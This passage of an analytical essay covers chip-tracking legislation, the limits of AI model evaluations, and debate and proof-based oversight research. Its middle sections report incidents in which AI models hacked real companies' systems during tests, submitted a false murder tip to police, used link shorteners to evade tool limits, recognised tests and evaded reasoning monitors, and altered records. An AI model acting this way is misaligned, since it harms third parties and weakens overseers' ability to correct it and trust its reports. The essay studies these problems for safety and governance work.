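The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

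His account is still plausible. The H100 demonstration worked, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). But even if Nvidia can build the feature, the association could still be right that nobody has tested it on smugglers.

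Congress has already made concessions to these doubts. The 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the March text gave it a year. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered in June for the House's annual defence bill, would have the department first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. The rule could then require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the law was enacted. This version would not direct the department to require kill switches or, for location checks, physical changes to chips. The department could also waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness and certain other conditions held.

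The June version weakened a provision important for enforcement. Under the March text, as Rehman quotes it, the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. In the June version, the rule "may include" this requirement. Without it, a chip could fail its check and BIS might never find out.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the defence package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) linked Congress's renewed interest to a scandal at Nvidia. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his was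 the last approval needed to attach three chip bills, including this one. Congress had not yet released the final text, so it wasn't clear whether reporting failed checks would be compulsory.

### Passing the law before the technology is ready

CSIS wants NIST to review whether chip-tracking technology works before Congress requires it. Supporters of the bill can reply that the requirement should come first, because nobody has much reason to make the technology work until the law requires it. Tracking adds costs and makes foreign customers suspicious, so a chip company that adds it alone may lose sales to one that doesn't.

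The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is a good precedent for legally requiring a solution before anyone has one. It required carmakers to cut several pollutants by about 90% within a few years, when they had no proven way to do it. They won extra time, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. An important reason the law worked was that the government could measure exhaust emissions. A legal requirement can make an organization responsible for a problem, but the organization will solve it properly only if someone can tell a real solution from a token one.

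Location checks come close to meeting that condition. The parts exist, the cost is low, and the government could hire people to try to fake a chip's position before relying on the results. A law with a deadline therefore seems better than waiting for a review, particularly since the June version of the bill includes its own study. The danger is that the Commerce Department meets the deadline by accepting attestations from companies it can't check. Fleet Intelligence appeared after the bill, which might suggest that the threat of a law was already having an effect, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

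The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has the job of enforcement, and Cotton and Huizenga admitted in their letter that "no tool is foolproof", so the bill isn't offloading the problem. Its weakness is that BIS may be too small for the work. Congress could fix that by increasing the bureau's budget, without waiting for new technology.

The argument for legislating first is much weaker for on-chip meters and proof of training. A legislature that required them now would be requiring something nobody has built, and regulators would have no established test for telling a good version from a bad one. Rival states don't share a legislature that could impose the requirement. Somebody has to pay for the research before negotiators need the results. Baker and colleagues suggest government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the American military research agency DARPA, but their suggestion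 doesn't make any of them responsible for the research.

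## What model evaluations assume and who acts on the results

Counting chips can show which AI models are big enough to worry about, but not which of them are dangerous. To find that out, testers might ask a model to break into a simulated computer network. If it succeeds, they have learned something definite. If it fails, the developer would like to conclude that the model is safe to release, but that conclusion needs four premises:

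1. Elicitation was adequate, so the testers drew out everything a determined user could.
2. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
3. The tests cover the risks that matter.
4. Someone will act on a bad result.

The last premise is that the developer will act on the results. If a developer would release the model whatever the tests found, testing it protects nobody. The conclusion needs all four premises, so the argument fails if any one of them is false.

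### Whether the testers tried hard enough

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of 100 attempts. By a statistical rule of thumb, when n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. The 3% figure allows only for luck, and better prompts, extra tools or further training could raise the success rate itself.

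Developers often mention elicitation when they report their tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests without the safeguards its public models have, to measure what the underlying model can do.

Outside testers may not be able to evaluate a model fully. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded public version of its Mythos 5 model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate it. The model refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, including every prompt in the ProgramBench benchmark. Some testers also withheld their confidential questions because they disliked Anthropic's new data retention policy.

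Anthropic also said that Fable 5 would be less effective at requests aimed at building leading AI models, and that users would not see this happening (quoted in Willison 2026). A tester who got a poor result on such a task couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard was holding it back.

Testing a model with its safeguards on is the right way to judge what ordinary customers can do with the product, but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy, because the thief can run the copy without the safeguards.

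### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. A 2025 study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked models whether an interaction was a test or a real task. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at telling the two apart in scenarios where it acted as an agent. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test and then worked to get around it.

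Newer models seem to be getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's tests, recorded more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. So some reports do discuss the assumption that models behave the same way in tests and in use, and their findings are not reassuring.

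Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model would have behaved worse without one. It does reduce how much a good result is worth. Let h be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose that a model without one always passes, and that a model with one passes with probability q. After a pass, the probability of a hidden objective is

hq / (hq + 1 − h)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that models without one always pass the evaluation. If a model with a hidden objective passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If such a model always recognises the test and hides its objective, the probability stays at 5%, however many tests of the same kind it passes.

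### What behavioural testing cannot establish

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu focus on the case where q is 1. They argue that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Test scores therefore can't put an upper limit on the chance that the property is there. Yet governments increasingly ask for evidence that models have no hidden objectives and won't escape control.

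Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent parties can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from result to claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They compared the model access that each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks seems to require for its evidence with the access outside testers usually get. In every case, the usual access was insufficient for at least one claim. They acknowledge that the comparison involves a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

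Seth and Sankarapu's main example of a law that kept developers' safety claims without the checks on them is California's SB 53. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 became law in 2025 without either requirement, though developers must still describe how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu wrongly say that civil penalties were also dropped. The enacted law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

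They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a system is biased by a given measure or whether a model has a particular ability. They don't accuse anyone of fraud, and they don't think looking inside models is ready to replace testing.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add some internal evidence. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe with those error rates would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. They propose a trial on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters because the full set of checks isn't yet practical on the leading models, which are much larger.

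The paper gives the most weight to the objection that internal evidence could turn out to be just as fragile, while looking more scientific. It recommends that governments ask developers to prove less if the trial fails. This seems right whether or not probes work. Test scores can prove that something is absent only if the model wasn't hiding anything, and a law that demands such proof but accepts test scores ignores that condition.

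"Cannot verify" is a little too strong for the models of 2026. Testers regularly catch models misbehaving, so q is presumably below 1 for most models. But nobody knows its value, and it could rise unnoticed if a model recognises more tests.

### Which risks the tests cover

Developers are most open about which risks their reports don't cover. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It said in the introduction that it was leaving out threats where people deliberately doing harm are central, as well as milder faults such as flattering the user. In its August 2026 risk report, the company covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't claim there that these are the only risks.

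Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to state. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* described that model as "overall substantially more aligned than its predecessor". In July 2026 the same model sent the police a made-up tip about a murder. A model can be better than the last one and still do this, but it is hard to imagine a tester writing a test for it in advance.

Progress on a known test can also leave related problems unsolved. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on scenarios in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, a post on its Alignment Science Blog described new kinds of misbehaviour, including agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript.

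### Tests that reached real people

All four premises take for granted that testing is itself harmless. In 2026 it sometimes wasn't.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find hidden data on a simulated network built by an outside company, Irregular. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

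Anthropic found the three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Each time, it identified the company as real but continued. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Early in that run it had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A third model, which Anthropic was using only for research, broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

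Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This clearly states the missing premise, but Anthropic wrote it after the premise had failed. Either company could have checked the connection beforehand, but neither did. To its credit, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The follow-up also weakened the most reassuring explanation, that the models had simply believed their instructions. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still attacked.

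Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases from both tests and ordinary tasks. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

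In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Its task was to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it landed on a page about the killing. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled somebody "matching the description", although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

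In this case the designers knew the connection was live, and they relied on a list of prohibitions to keep the model's actions away from real people. The list banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but it didn't mention forms.

The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while testing Mythos 5, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its practice.

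Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the setting less realistic and may make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. Making tests safer can therefore make their results less informative about how models behave in use.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

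Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic several times, beginning with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It hasn't always agreed. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this.

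On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's August report had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, as of July, from very low to low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

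Two people can agree that a risk is low for different reasons, and so disagree about how long it will stay low. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too. If it is safe because it can't yet do enough damage, that conclusion gets weaker with each more capable model. The argument for safety then has to rely more on how models behave, which is what tests are least able to show.

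### Who acts on a bad result

Reports on a model's abilities rarely include much about who will act on the findings. That is usually covered in the developer's safety framework, a separate document that sets out what the company will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. The company runs the tests, interprets the results and decides on the release. METR, an outside evaluator, can say publicly that a conclusion lacks support, but it can't delay a product.

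Companies do sometimes act. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved teams to other work until they met certain security criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training, slowed some releases and offered some models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping altogether. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier the company built that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

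Governments have taken on a smaller part of the job. In October 2026 the White House required AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can still lower the standards in their frameworks, but they must publish any materially changed version and their reasons within 30 days.

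### Anthropic's insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection as models become more capable. Its third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard against theft of a model's weights. A revision that took effect on 14 May 2025 narrowed this standard, which still covers employees in general but no longer covers sophisticated insiders, such as people with access to the systems that process the weights. The standard had already excluded attacks in which a hostile state recruits someone inside the company.

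Anthropic explained that it would still control most insider risk and would strengthen these protections as it prepared for the next level. A reasonable argument for this is that people who need the weights for their jobs are the hardest to stop from taking them, and strict controls would slow down everyone else. But the people who need the weights are also the best placed to steal a model.

The timing looked bad because Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the launch of Claude Opus 4 eight days after the revision, so it had relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it. But in the launch announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*, Anthropic claimed only that the security measures "make it harder to steal model weights", which is true even if they can't stop a skilled insider. This wasn't offloading, because Anthropic narrowed its standard, kept its claim modest and remained responsible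 for what the standard no longer covered.

### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company measures before a release. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

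Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Among the 3,160 participants, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

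Given these results, OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out of its framework looks defensible but open to question. The results show that persuasion can be measured and that AI is already very good at it, so a lack of measurements is no reason to exclude it. But neither experiment shows harm on the scale the framework is meant to address, and the stealth result is evidence against one of the more frightening possibilities. A 21-point shift after an open argument might also fade, and people who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them can end the conversation.

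In practice, a persuasion score can no longer hold up a release under the framework. OpenAI has said it is responsible for banning campaigns that misuse its chatbot, but it can do this only after it has released the model and noticed the misuse. The EU has since taken on part of the problem. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that companies must assess. OpenAI's framework claims to prepare for particular kinds of severe harm, and it can support that claim without covering persuasion. But advertising a model as safe for elections because it had passed the framework's tests would be offloading.

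### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was unusually direct about who would act on a bad result. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that the world might end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

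That argument has some force, because a pause by one company removes only that company's contribution to the risk and gives up its influence over the rest of the industry. But every developer can make the same argument, and the more careful a company believes itself to be, the more convincing the argument will seem to it. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

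Unlike the other two changes, this one removed the party responsible for deciding when to stop development. Testing can't prevent a catastrophe unless someone makes that decision, which is at least as hard as running the tests. Anthropic thinks a pause has to involve several developers, but no government or industry body has taken responsibility for ordering one. Axios reports that the leading companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work, which is a softer term than "pausing" and doesn't put anyone in charge.

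The change still isn't offloading by itself, because Anthropic announced it and dropped the promise along with the task. But three of the four conditions are met, and the fourth depends on what Anthropic says from now on. If it presents its evaluations as a way to keep dangerous models from being released, it needs to add that it may release one anyway if its competitors would.

The company has so far done more than its revised policy requires. In 2026, months after dropping the commitment, it paused some training when its models broke into other people's computers. But a company that pauses voluntarily can decide how bad a result has to be to justify a pause and how long the pause should last.

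## Oversight schemes that assume a good judge or a correct specification

A company can pause over a bad result only if somebody recognises that it is bad. Recognising bad results gets harder as AI systems take on work that people can't follow, such as a proof thousands of pages long. Some researchers want a second AI to help by arguing against the first. Others want a mathematical proof that an AI will stay within set limits, and legislators have often required a person to supervise it. All three approaches still rely on people to do something difficult, such as judge an argument correctly or define harm.

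### Debate between two AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through a game in which two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The verdict is the only reward, and one system's gain is the other's loss. If an opponent can expose any false answer, the best strategy is to give a true one.

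The judge doesn't have to consider every argument, because the debaters narrow the dispute down. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, which is one too many. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob picks it. She then splits that half, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge has only had to check some additions and whether one number is prime.

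Irving and colleagues proved that debates like this could settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy. For real debates, they relied on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that experiments would have to show where it holds.

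Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. A program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but the liar could only choose which true pixels to reveal. Human judges also face false statements and persuasive language, and the researchers worried that people might accept whatever they already believed.

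### Errors that nobody can find

The debate about primes works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from knowing this. They had people debate physics questions and found remedies for several tricks. For instance, if a debater changed the meaning of a word halfway through, the opponent could question a copy of that debater saved when the word was first used. They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake.

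One example uses a number too large to factor in practice. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater insists that it has none, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong without identifying it, and the judge can't easily tell which complaint is justified.

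Now suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps and only one is wrong. If Bob has to guess which one, the debate reaches it one time in 1,000. The other 999 times, the judge sees a correct step and sides with Alice, just as if her whole argument had been sound.

A debater defending a wrong answer can easily build an argument that almost certainly contains a false claim, without knowing which claim is false. The debater picks supporting claims that would each probably be true if the answer were right, but would have only an even chance of being true if it were wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten of them have a 99.9% chance of including at least one that is false.

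Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may only be able to verify arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They thought many important decisions lacked such an argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. If Alice has buried a mistake that neither of them can find, Bob can lower his probabilities and she can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable, so she loses. Bob needs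 only about as much computing power as Alice.

The drawback is that Bob can do the same to a true argument. Suppose Alice's answer depends on 1,000 claims, all true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. She gains almost nothing by disputing a figure that is off by a tenth of a percentage point. But if the claims are independent, Bob's figures imply only a 37% chance that all of them are true. An answer that would still hold if 100 claims were false would be much safer. Bob's figures imply one false claim on average, so the chance of more than 100 is below 1%, even if false claims tend to occur together.

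Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. They proved that an honest Alice can win if she can find a stable argument whose parts can be settled. If she can't, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true. Instability therefore makes debate less useful but doesn't make the protocol accept false answers, which is an improvement on the original rules.

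Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and Barnes and Christiano's experience suggests that many don't. Stability is also difficult to define. The definition in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed. The title refers to avoiding obfuscation, but the abstract claims only to "mitigate" it "under certain stability assumptions". This states the exclusion fairly, since anyone who reads past the title will see the condition.

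### How well judges do in experiments

In both forms of debate, a judge still decides the outcome. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested human judges in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong. AI models also acted as judges.

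| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, while a single adviser didn't, which supports the basic idea. But individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with only two possible answers. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their p-value for this is 1.0, so it isn't evidence of an effect.

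Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

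Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction, so average rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But training is likely to select in a similar way, because it rewards whatever persuades the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

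In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They could see the problem because the maths problems had known answers. Without known answers, researchers might see that the critic kept winning but not that it was fooling the judge.

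In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weaker AI judge, using programming and logic problems and five pairs of models. A critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the judge tended to summarise the critic's points without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily run the same test before relying on a judge.

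A stronger judge, or several different ones, may not be enough either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that neither restores trust when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, and recommends making the judge commit to its own answer first. That evidence comes from judges who hear only one side. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a problem that also applies to debate. Most oversight methods break a hard question into parts and assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. In alignment research, experts will disagree about some of the parts, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether the next model is scheming. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has shown how often they are.

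### A safety case with blank boxes

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company would train the agent through debate to be honest. It would then have to defend four claims:

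1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
4. So few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim depends on the agent taking fewer bad actions than serious sabotage requires. If 0.1% of its 10,000 actions are bad, it takes ten bad actions, which is tolerable if serious sabotage requires 50 but not if it requires five. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, since a scheming agent might save its errors for when they do the most damage. They also restrict the argument to settings where a few errors can't be disastrous, a condition they say the most dangerous systems probably won't meet.

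The other claims rest on assumptions that Buhl and colleagues list at the start. The debate rules must defeat obfuscated arguments, and human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough, without systematic bias. Training must also explore all the good strategies. A model could prevent training from reinforcing a strategy by never trying it. For example, it could withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. Where they had no evidence for a claim, they left its box in the diagram blank. They concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

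The sketch uses assume-guarantee reasoning, labels the missing components and makes a modest claim, which puts it about as far from offloading as a proposal can get. Most of its authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which used it as the basis for the alignment part of its research agenda, so at least one organisation has taken on the open problems. Researchers can also work on each missing component separately. Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscation, Kenton and colleagues' results bear on whether training works, and Liu and colleagues' results count against the assumption about judges.

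A list of assumptions can still be incomplete. The sketch includes a claim that the ideal form of debate has no further problems. The authors would support this claim by having people try to break the argument, which is sensible but can't reveal a problem that nobody thinks of.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment mostly justify existing systems, whereas engineers in older industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This is a good warning to companies that write a safety case in the week before a launch. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who wrote theirs before the system existed to find out what research it would need.

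### Replacing the judge with a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI should support their safety claims with something closer to the calculations engineers use to design bridges. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4%. They argue that testing alone can't provide the same confidence. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

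The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

Engineers already do this for some aircraft controllers and for robots that have to avoid collisions. It is much harder to guarantee that a chatbot will never give harmful advice. The world model would have to predict what happens to people who follow the advice, and the specification would have to settle cases where people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. The problem of finding one is known as eliciting latent knowledge.

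Critics therefore place most of the difficulty in the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling unpredictable people by allowing for a range of possible behaviour and proving that the AI is safe for all of it. If the range is too narrow, the proof misses something a person might really do. If it includes everything a person could do after reading a message, the AI may not be able to send any messages. A commenter on co-author Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would find a usable range for human psychology, or specify that an AI mustn't exploit it. Another comment called it "risible" to claim that people could specify and verify nontrivial safety properties.

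The approach needs only a measurable limit on the risk, because the specification can itself be about probabilities. Martinez Suñe made this point in reply to Andrew Dickson, who had objected that most advocates believed they could guarantee a failure rate of zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They said that a world model should include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

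(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000. The formula makes this decline on long tasks explicit, but it also shows how accurate the model would have to be. A 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps needs an ε of about one in a million, and somebody has to justify that figure.

They also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to success, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route. Their best reply was that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. That is true, and Buhl and colleagues' list has the same advantage, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it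 easier to satisfy.

Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee relative to a world model, and they treat building that model and the specification as part of their own research programme, so they aren't offloading either problem. They expected AI to make proofs easier to produce, and it has, so even more of the remaining difficulty now lies in the model and the specification.

### "Governable AI" and its rules

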